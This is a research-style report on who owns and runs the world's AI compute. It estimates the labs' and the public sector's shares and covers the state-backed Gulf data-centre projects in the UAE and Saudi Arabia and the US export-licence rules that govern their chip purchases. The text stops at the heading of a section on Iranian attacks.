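The labs' share of the world's running AI compute depends on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the labs' 6.1 million made up 38% of that. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the labs used about half. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably under half.

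On the three-month assumption, about 10 million H100e were used for something else. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 0.7 million of these for search, advertising and other internal services, and that Meta used about 0.8 million for recommender systems. Chinese companies had up to 1 million more. Epoch also estimates that Google rented about 1.1 million to cloud customers, but these customers included Anthropic, so that figure overlaps with the labs' total.

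This leaves more than 7 million H100e with no public breakdown. Users include smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon, and businesses that make images and video or do research in biology and robotics. This group also includes public bodies that rent from cloud companies. Cloud companies use some of these chips, perhaps as much as 5% of the world total, to run the labs' models for their own customers.

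The share left for everyone else is likely to shrink. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the total and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, their share would double in about two and a half years.

### The public share since 2019

Governments and universities once owned most of the largest AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025, is the main source on how that changed. It draws on public information about 501 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each machine had AI chips and, when it opened, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The researchers classed a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university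 did. A third category covered shared ownership and private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government.

The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance, or about 44,000 H100 equivalents.

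The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year during this period, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones, so the gap doubled about every two years. The researchers attribute the widening gap to the commercial value of AI, which attracted more private money than science budgets could match. Companies also build dozens of large machines to serve their users, whereas a government usually builds a few for research.

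The 15% public share applies only to the dataset, which covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The machines in it totalled about 1.1 million H100e, of which roughly 170,000 were public. If the dataset covered public and private machines equally well, governments and universities would have owned between 0.8 and 1.7 million H100e worldwide, equivalent to at least 19 El Capitans. That is hard to believe, since governments publicise their big machines more often than companies do. If the dataset included every public machine, the true public share was between 1.5% and 3%.

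The actual figure is probably closer to the low end. It could be higher, most likely because of undisclosed Chinese machines, since Chinese owners stopped reporting to the TOP500 in 2022. The study's definition of public ownership is also too narrow for a discussion of state-backed programmes, because state-owned companies would count as private.

### Changes during 2026

Epoch AI's breakdown by owner ends in December 2025, and the total has grown since. If compute sold in 2026 is 2.5 times that of 2025, in line with the trend since 2024, the cumulative total will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

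Some of those TPUs now belong to Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner. Broadcom's target for 2026 was one gigawatt, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e at 2.3 H100e each. Anthropic owned almost no chips in 2025, but with these it could own more computing capacity than CoreWeave had that year.

State-linked buyers have also made large purchases, though on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) gives the limit for each company as the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each limit is about 88,500 H100e, or four days of TPU shipments at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

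Customs records provide a separate check on how much AI compute states could own. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI uses trade data to estimate where they end up. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% includes every state programme in the Gulf, Europe, Japan, South Korea and India, plus all commercial data centres there and elsewhere. The American share is still rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News.

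Some evidence points the other way. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew faster from other customers than from the hyperscalers. Those other customers include state-backed projects, but also specialist cloud companies and ordinary businesses, and Nvidia did not say how much of the growth came from each.

### Where states rank

Public machines in the dataset totalled 170,000 H100e in March 2025. At a growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, they would have reached about 275,000 by the end of the year, or 550,000 if the dataset missed half of all public machines. This rough estimate assumes that public machines as a group grew as fast as the leading ones, so it is good only to the nearest few hundred thousand. The world's governments and universities would then have owned about as much as SpaceXAI, or less.

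Outside the labs, hyperscalers rank first by a wide margin. They would still rank first without the chips that DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use, because Google alone would have several times the public total. Specialist cloud companies and Chinese companies rank next, in an uncertain order. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist clouds in America and Europe combined. If so, these 16 companies together have less than 1.7 million H100e, though dozens of smaller firms and Asian ones would add to that. Chinese companies have just over 1 million, or between 1.3 and 2.7 million including smuggled chips.

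States rank below both groups, so leaving out the hyperscalers raises states' share but doesn't put them first. Owners other than the hyperscalers and SpaceXAI had about 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which public bodies would have had 5–10%. Individual companies could also outrank individual states. The carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training compute in September 2025, nearly three times El Capitan's total.

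States rank much higher if chips are counted by who backs them rather than who owns them. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or help to arrange. These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, a year in which it sold roughly 9 million H100e. If these customers bought the same mix of chips at the same prices as others, they got about 1.3 million H100e, a quarter of all computing power outside the hyperscalers and SpaceXAI. This would put state-backed projects roughly level with Chinese companies. But Epoch AI believes companies own most of these projects, and many of those companies are specialist clouds, so this estimate overlaps with the specialist clouds' total.

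## Gulf campuses built by state companies and let to American tenants

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are paying for large numbers of AI chips that others will mostly use. State-linked companies in both countries are building data centres, filling them with American chips and letting much of the capacity to American AI companies. Few of the chips are running yet. Stargate UAE, a site in Abu Dhabi intended for OpenAI, had no running compute on record in mid-November 2026. The Saudi company Humain has a working cluster of AMD chips, which it aims to expand to about 33,000 H100e by the end of the year.

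### How the arrangement works

A Gulf government or its investment fund supplies capital and land. A state-linked company builds the data centre and connects it to the grid. American firms supply chips and networking, and sometimes run the machines. A tenant then leases the capacity.

The roles are split differently in the two projects that are furthest along:

| Role | Stargate UAE | Humain's AMD cluster |
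|---|---|---|
| State backer | Abu Dhabi, through G42 | Saudi Arabia, through the Public Investment Fund |
| Builder | Khazna, a G42 company | Humain |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | AMD |
| Chip owner | probably G42 | probably Humain |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain |
| User | OpenAI | Humain's cloud customers |

The Emirati column shows a landlord with one very large tenant. The Saudi column is closer to an ordinary cloud company, though a state-owned one, and Humain is also planning capacity for single large tenants.

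A tenant avoids most of the upfront cost. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, puts the capital cost at $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. The rent is not public. At $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, the price range for long contracts in 2025, the first 200 megawatts would bring in $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year and earn back their capital cost in about 2.3 to 2.9 years, before electricity and staff costs.

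The Gulf states also want access to the tenants' products. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal in which the Emirates become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide, with further uses in government, energy, healthcare and education. In return the Emirates invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. The finished cluster would run American models on Emirati property, and Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said it could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

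OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, covering uses from government permits to the investments of the sovereign fund Mubadala (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Abu Dhabi could therefore become a shareholder in OpenAI as well as its landlord and customer.

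Humain uses investment to find tenants. It plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in Saudi Arabia. Humain has already led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American developer of video models.

### G42, Khazna and MGX

Three Emirati companies appear in most of the announcements. One is G42, the AI company leading the campus project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Mubadala is one of its backers. G42 is therefore state-linked, though not a government department, and outside investors such as Microsoft also own shares.

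Khazna Data Centres, which belongs to G42, builds the campuses. MGX, an investment firm, buys stakes in AI companies and infrastructure. It has raised $49 billion through an AI fund and wants more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. A stake in an AI company gives MGX a claim on profits and perhaps some influence, but no right to use the company's chips. MGX may also come to own chips directly. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department will "favorably review" applications to ship semiconductors and servers to the Emirates for projects that involve the firm.

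Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake in the firm. A sale would raise money and could secure G42's supply of American chips. It would also give an American company control of the owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, so the site would hardly count as a state holding.

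### The campus and its first cluster

The Emirati and American presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres, with nuclear, solar and gas power. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the campus, and its first phase is two buildings with 200 megawatts between them. (After Iranian attacks in the region, the government is likely to spread the later phases over several sites.)

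Only the first gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt target has a named tenant. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, G42 official Al Kaissi spoke of "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers.

American companies are involved in nearly every stage of that first gigawatt. G42 develops the site, Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, according to TechGist Africa's *G42's Stargate UAE*. Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

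Epoch AI last updated its entry on 18 November 2026:

| Date | IT power | Compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | 0 MW | 0 H100e | current status |
| 1 December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 H100e | forecast |
| 1 January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 H100e | forecast |

The entry lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. The first-phase figure equals about 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips at 2.53 H100e each. The remaining 800 megawatts would add 1.77 million H100e, or 2,210 per megawatt. That ratio falls between the first phase's 1,265 and the roughly 3,540 of a site full of Rubin chips, so the forecast seems to be based on either a mix of chips or a cautious estimate of the newer ones. If the whole remainder used Rubin chips, the cluster would reach about 3.1 million H100e.

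### Whether the first phase has started

The latest satellite image in Epoch AI's entry, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of work on any others. Epoch AI based its December 2026 forecast on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which had fallen more than a year behind schedule and was due that same month. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman, but the builders were working faster, so Epoch AI expected both sites to be ready at about the same time.

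This is weak evidence for a start in a particular month. The entry's "operational" for 1 December was a forecast, so although that date has now passed, it doesn't show what happened.

Official dates have slipped a little. OpenAI and G42 promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026 without naming a month. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, told a conference that the phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026 the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave only "2026" on 26 October. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the first 200 megawatts as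 "supposed to be live this year".

The first phase was probably not running in mid-November, because none of these reports mentions a start and a landlord with 100,000 working chips would have good reason to announce one. It may have started since, or part of it could start before the full 200 megawatts is ready. Until someone confirms a start, the running compute at Stargate UAE should count as zero.

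The date for the full gigawatt is less certain still. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, work on eight more 100-megawatt buildings starts together in December 2025 and takes 18 months each, like the first two, which would complete the cluster by the third quarter of 2027. Staggered starts are more realistic, so the median estimate is January 2028. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 itself expected the full cluster in three years, or late 2028. With no newer image, there is little reason to prefer the earlier date.

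The site would be a modest addition to OpenAI's compute, since its first phase comes to 4% or 5% of the 5.2 to 7.0 million H100e that OpenAI probably has at the end of 2026. Much of it may also go to inference. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as a regional platform from which American companies can serve nearly half of the world's population with little delay. Being close to users matters for inference but hardly at all for a training run that lasts for weeks. OpenAI could still train models there.

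### How many chips G42 may use itself

Neither government has published how many chips G42 may keep for its own models. The U.S. Department of Commerce states that the campus's compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". G42's cloud business, Core42, could qualify as an approved provider, but the statement doesn't guarantee it any compute.

The public figures concern what G42 may buy:

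- **What it had.** In December 2025 Al Mubarak put the country's holding at a "couple of thousand" chips. He probably meant those of Emirati companies, since Microsoft had said a month earlier that it alone had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country, or about 6,800 H100e.
- **What the first large licence allowed.** In November 2025 the United States let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, or about 88,500 H100e.
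- **What a wider agreement may allow.** Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the Emirates, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Epoch AI reads the reported agreements as allowing "G42 and/or Oracle" to acquire 100,000 a year.

Under the reported deal, G42 could buy 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the total and about as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE needs. If G42 buys the chips for that phase and leases them to OpenAI, it uses up a year's allowance and has none left for its own researchers. If Oracle buys them instead, G42 keeps its allowance for other uses, but the state owns only the land and the buildings.

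The rest of the cluster has the same problem, because reaching Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 would take another 200,000 Rubin chips in about 13 months, and the reported allowance would take two years to cover that many. An American rule change in July 2026 lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, so the allowance may no longer limit its purchases. But being able to buy more chips does not free any that OpenAI has leased.

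The best estimate for G42's own use therefore ranges from the few thousand chips it had before the licence to roughly 90,000 H100e, if it leases out none of the 35,000 GB300s from the first licence. The 2026 figure looks closer to the low end, because G42 has a tenant waiting and the licensed chips would fill only about a third of the first phase.

G42, an Emirati company, trained its 2023 Arabic-English model Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a machine in California that it built with the American chip company Cerebras. Chips inside the Emirates therefore give an incomplete picture of the compute that Emirati companies control.

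### Humain and its suppliers

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes the fund as Humain's owner. Aramco, the national oil company, has a 49% stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). If so, the state controls both of Humain's large shareholders.

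State money has paid for most of Humain's growth so far, but the fund now wants its companies to draw on it less. Humain is preparing to go public, and Amin has named 2029 as the target for a listing in Riyadh and New York. It is also trying to raise $2.5 billion from investors for data centres. Hancock reports that an adviser at Alvarez & Marsal pointed out that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, before most of the money is spent.

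Humain has also borrowed from the state's National Infrastructure Fund, signing two loans on 8 November 2026 worth up to $667 million in total. The first, of up to $293 million, pays for chips in about 25 megawatts of data centre. The second, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could supply 1 gigawatt. At the $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's figures imply for Stargate UAE, 25 megawatts would cost about $950 million, so the first loan would cover less than a third of that. Nexithon Technologies interprets the larger loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips.

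Humain has agreements with four American companies, which differ a good deal in substance.

In May 2025 Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips. In November 2025 Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or related technologies in Saudi Arabia and the United States. A more specific plan in October 2026 was for up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of the 600,000, and Humain has not said whether it counts towards the earlier targets.

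In November 2025, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Humain and the networking company Cisco. Nine months later, AMD (2026) reported that a cluster of its MI355X chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia. The venture plans to deploy up to 250 megawatts of newer MI400 chips, with the first coming online in the second half of 2027, and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

Amazon is building its own $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia, due to open in December 2026 according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). Amazon will own that capacity, so it isn't a state holding. Separately, Amazon and Humain said in November 2025 that they planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh.

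In November 2025, Humain and xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced a 500-megawatt data centre for the lab. It is the Saudi project most like Stargate UAE, with a state company as landlord and a frontier lab as tenant.

The first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom on the Red Sea is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam rather than the United States, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius rents computing to other companies, so the eventual users could be anywhere. Humain also has a deal with Together AI, an American company that runs openly available models for its customers, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*.

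### What is running in Saudi Arabia

The AMD cluster is the only part of these plans that Humain and its partners have announced as running. AMD did not give a chip count in its statement. In a Middle East AI News newsletter, Amin says Humain will deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, calls the site the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States. An MI355X performs about 5,030 teraFLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic, or 2.54 H100e, so 13,000 of them equal about 33,000 H100e. The number of chips running in August could have been much lower.

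Here is how the main Saudi plans stood in the autumn of 2026:

| Status | Project | Size | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running since August 2026 | AMD MI355X chips, rented out by Humain | 13,000 chips expected by December | up to 33,000 |
| Due to start in late 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips | 14 MW, about 6,000 chips | about 15,000 |
| Planned for June 2027 | Nvidia Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer | 50 MW, about 15,000 chips | about 133,000 |
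| Planned for July or August 2027 | Nvidia Rubin chips for Humain Cloud | 20 MW, about 6,000 chips | about 53,000 |
| Planned from the second half of 2027 | AMD MI400 chips | up to 250 MW | unknown |
| Target for 2030 | All of Humain's AI capacity | 1.9 GW | unknown |
| Target for 2034 | All of Humain's AI capacity | over 6 GW | unknown |

The split of the Rubin chips assumes that chip counts are proportional to megawatts. Both Rubin projects still depended on final agreements in October 2026, so "contracted" would overstate their status. The targets include the smaller projects listed above them, so adding up the rows would count some capacity several times.

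The AMD project for 2027 could be by far the largest of the near-term plans. If MI400 chips deliver about as much compute per megawatt as Rubin chips, 250 megawatts would support nearly 900,000 H100e. But the announced capacity is a maximum, deployment only begins in 2027, and the partners have not published a date for reaching it.

Construction is at an early stage at several sites and has not yet added any running chips. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, with an option to double it, was still out to tender in mid-October. Humain has also appointed an infrastructure contractor to help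 with early planning for a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

Saudi data-centre capacity rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 in early 2026, according to official figures. These figures cover all kinds of data centres, many of which host websites, company records and government services, so converting the 467 megawatts to H100e would overstate the country's AI compute.

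### How many chips Humain may use itself

Humain has not published what share of its compute goes to its own researchers either. It rents out the AMD cluster for both training and inference. The 20 megawatts of Rubin chips for Humain Cloud are presumably for rent too, since Humain sells cloud capacity.

Excluding the chips for the unnamed American customer, Humain could have at most around 100,000 H100e for its own use by about August 2027. This total includes 33,000 H100e of AMD chips, 15,000 of Blackwell Ultra and 53,000 of Rubin, and assumes that every delivery arrives on time and Humain rents out none of it. The limit at the end of 2026 is about 48,000, assuming all the Blackwell Ultra chips arrive in the first quarter of deployment. The real figure must be lower, because customers were already using the AMD cluster in August.

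Humain can reassign chips to its own engineers more easily than G42 can reassign those it leases to OpenAI, because a cloud company can take back some of its machines when short rental contracts end. It would lose the rent, and a company preparing to sell shares needs that revenue.

### Models trained in the Gulf

Institutions in both countries have trained their own language models, and those for which figures are public needed far less compute than frontier models. A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is:

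**training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to run it through the model and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The table applies the formula to four Gulf models and, for comparison, to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

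| Model | Maker | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Relative to Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| Falcon 3 7B (2024) | Technology Innovation Institute | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Abu Dhabi | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 13% |
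| ALLaM 7B (2024) | Saudi Data and AI Authority | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

**Falcon** is a family of openly available models from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100 chips, or about 1,300 H100e, for about 7 million GPU-hours. It rented those chips from Amazon's cloud, so in that case the state was the American company's tenant. The institute used 1,024 H100s for Falcon 3's main training run.

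The K2 models come from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi and are unrelated to Kimi K2, a Chinese model. The university and G42 released K2 Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning, in September 2025. They built it on Qwen2.5-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so they avoided the most expensive part of the work. The university trained the later K2-V2 from scratch.

ALLaM is a family of Arabic and English models. The Saudi data authority trained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English. It made other versions by further training Meta's Llama 2 models on more Arabic text. Humain later took over ALLaM and released a 34-billion-parameter version with its chatbot in August 2025. AMD repeats Humain's description of its Arabic models as among the most advanced from the Arab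 world, which is a narrower claim than being at the frontier.

The Falcon institute and the university are separate from G42, so they would need an allocation or a rental contract to use chips that G42 owns, as they would with any other cloud company.

Modest numbers of current chips could repeat all of these runs. A GB300 has a dense 16-bit rate of about 2,500 teraFLOP/s. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the 35,000 chips in G42's first licence could repeat K2-V2 in about 40 hours and Llama 3.1 405B in less than two weeks. Humain's 13,000 AMD chips could repeat ALLaM 7B in about five hours. A Gulf institution with access to either fleet for a few months could train a model many times larger than any in the table, if it had the data and engineers and no tenant had already leased the chips.

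## Export licences, war and power supply: limits on the Gulf campuses

Gulf states need the US government's permission to buy advanced American chips, and the United Arab Emirates waited a year for the first delivery under its 2025 agreement. By the time the chips arrived in May 2026, Iranian missiles and drones had damaged data centres in the country. The government has since begun to reconsider where to build most of its planned campus. Electricity supply would become a problem only as the campus grows, because the first buildings need about 1% of the electricity the country uses and the full campus would need about a quarter.

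### How Washington came to approve the sales

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. The exporter normally applies for a licence and names the company that will receive the chips and those that will use them. BIS can refuse the licence, limit the quantity or attach conditions. It can also exempt particular buyers, as it did for several in the Emirates in July 2026.

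The Biden administration tightened chip controls in 2023 but also supported a partnership between Microsoft and G42, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. The administration later drew up the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the Emirates' chip imports. The Trump administration rescinded that rule on 13 May 2025, the same week the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. A critical timeline from the Senate Banking Committee cites an estimate that the Emirates could now get three or four times as many chips.

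The agreement of May 2025 was only a framework. It gave the two governments 30 days to set up a working group, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. The figure of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year came from news reports. Reuters' sources said soon afterwards that Washington had no clear timeline for finishing the deal and had not yet defined the security controls. The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, which carried the Reuters report, adds that some American officials doubted the Emirates could keep the technology from adversaries. Gulf states had already installed 5G equipment from China's Huawei over American objections.

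G42's history added to the doubts. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration had considered putting the company on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers.

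### What Washington approved and what arrived

| Date | Step | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Framework agreement with the Emirates | 500,000 chips a year, according to news reports |
| Autumn 2025 | First licences under the framework | several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each |
| May 2026 | First delivery announced in the Emirates | unpublished |
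| July 2026 | Licence exemption for named buyers in the Emirates | no limit in the rule |

The first licences came after months of delay, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. The November approvals were the first for G42 and Humain with a published quantity. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 are about a third of the 100,000 a year it would have received under the reported deal.

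Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 now had the chips it needed for the first phase of the campus. By Epoch AI's figures, those chips would fill only a third of that phase, though chips bought by American companies could fill the rest. G42's Talal Al Kaissi told Semafor that the whole campus would "require a lot more".

Another six months passed before the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the "first batch" had arrived and more chips were on the way. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) gives no quantity. The country already had some advanced chips, including Microsoft's, so he presumably meant the first delivery under the new agreement. The delivery shows that licensing no longer blocked every shipment, but not how much of the 35,000 has reached G42.

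Humain has also received chips, and its AMD cluster has been running since August. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes its customers as in Saudi Arabia "and beyond". If the 13,000 AMD chips Humain expects by the end of the year count towards its limit, they will use about 37% of it.

Humain's plans for 2027 far exceed the 88,500 H100e that the November approval allows. The AMD cluster and the roughly 27,000 Nvidia chips in its October plan add up to about 234,000 H100e, or 2.6 times the limit. Even without the chips for an unnamed American customer, the total is about 101,000 H100e. Humain will therefore need further approvals, unless it has received some that neither side has announced.

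### Security conditions

Both November approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. BIS monitors compliance, but the department did not publish the requirements. More is known about G42's arrangements than about Humain's.

G42 must run its licensed chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, according to Fast Company Middle East. This is a set of compliance rules and controls that G42 wrote and the American government approved. After a meeting of the two governments in March 2026, the State Department described it as already operational.

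A second mechanism, the "common operating picture", would let American officials check who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build it. He said it could give policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's clusters. The Next Web says G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres that month. But in April the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The system was therefore probably unfinished in the spring, at least in the form Helberg described.

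The Emirates have also promised to match their investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States, and they reaffirmed this when Washington eased its export controls in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

### The rules in late 2026

On paper, the United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to any country. In practice BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the Emirates out of one of those groups, which by itself would have ended enforcement there. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the Emirates by name and exempted a list of buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable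 Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the list:

| Recipient in the Emirates | Licence for advanced AI chips | Expiry of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry | exempt | none stated |
| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | exempt | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | exempt | none stated |
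| Other state-owned companies, and contractors and grantees of government agencies | required | – |
| Any other company | required | – |

National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens the exceptions but keeps the licensing system, contrary to some press reports that it made advanced hardware licence-free for the whole country. An exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. Four of the five frontier labs are on it, directly or through a parent company, but Anthropic is not and would have to apply for a licence before taking delivery of chips in the UAE. A state-funded university might also have to apply, since the exemption for government agencies excludes their grantees.

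Companies can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. G42 and Core42 will have to go through this process if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends their exemption first. The deadline may explain why G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American firms.

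Washington can still let G42's exemption lapse, turn down new applicants or stop particular shipments under separate rules on military and other sensitive uses, which also apply to exempt buyers. It could also change the list quickly, because American law exempts export controls from public consultation and waiting periods. BIS issued the July rule without either and could withdraw the exemptions in the same way.

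The rule covers only the Emirates, so Humain presumably still depends on individual licences. According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are, so they can't avoid the controls by opening an office in the Gulf.

Al Kaissi, now Core42's chief executive, says the change will strengthen AI security and calls some commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS gives a more political reason, citing the Emirates' status as a major defence partner and their support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The war thus helped the Emirates get chips but also made it more dangerous to install them there.

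### Iranian attacks and the new site plan

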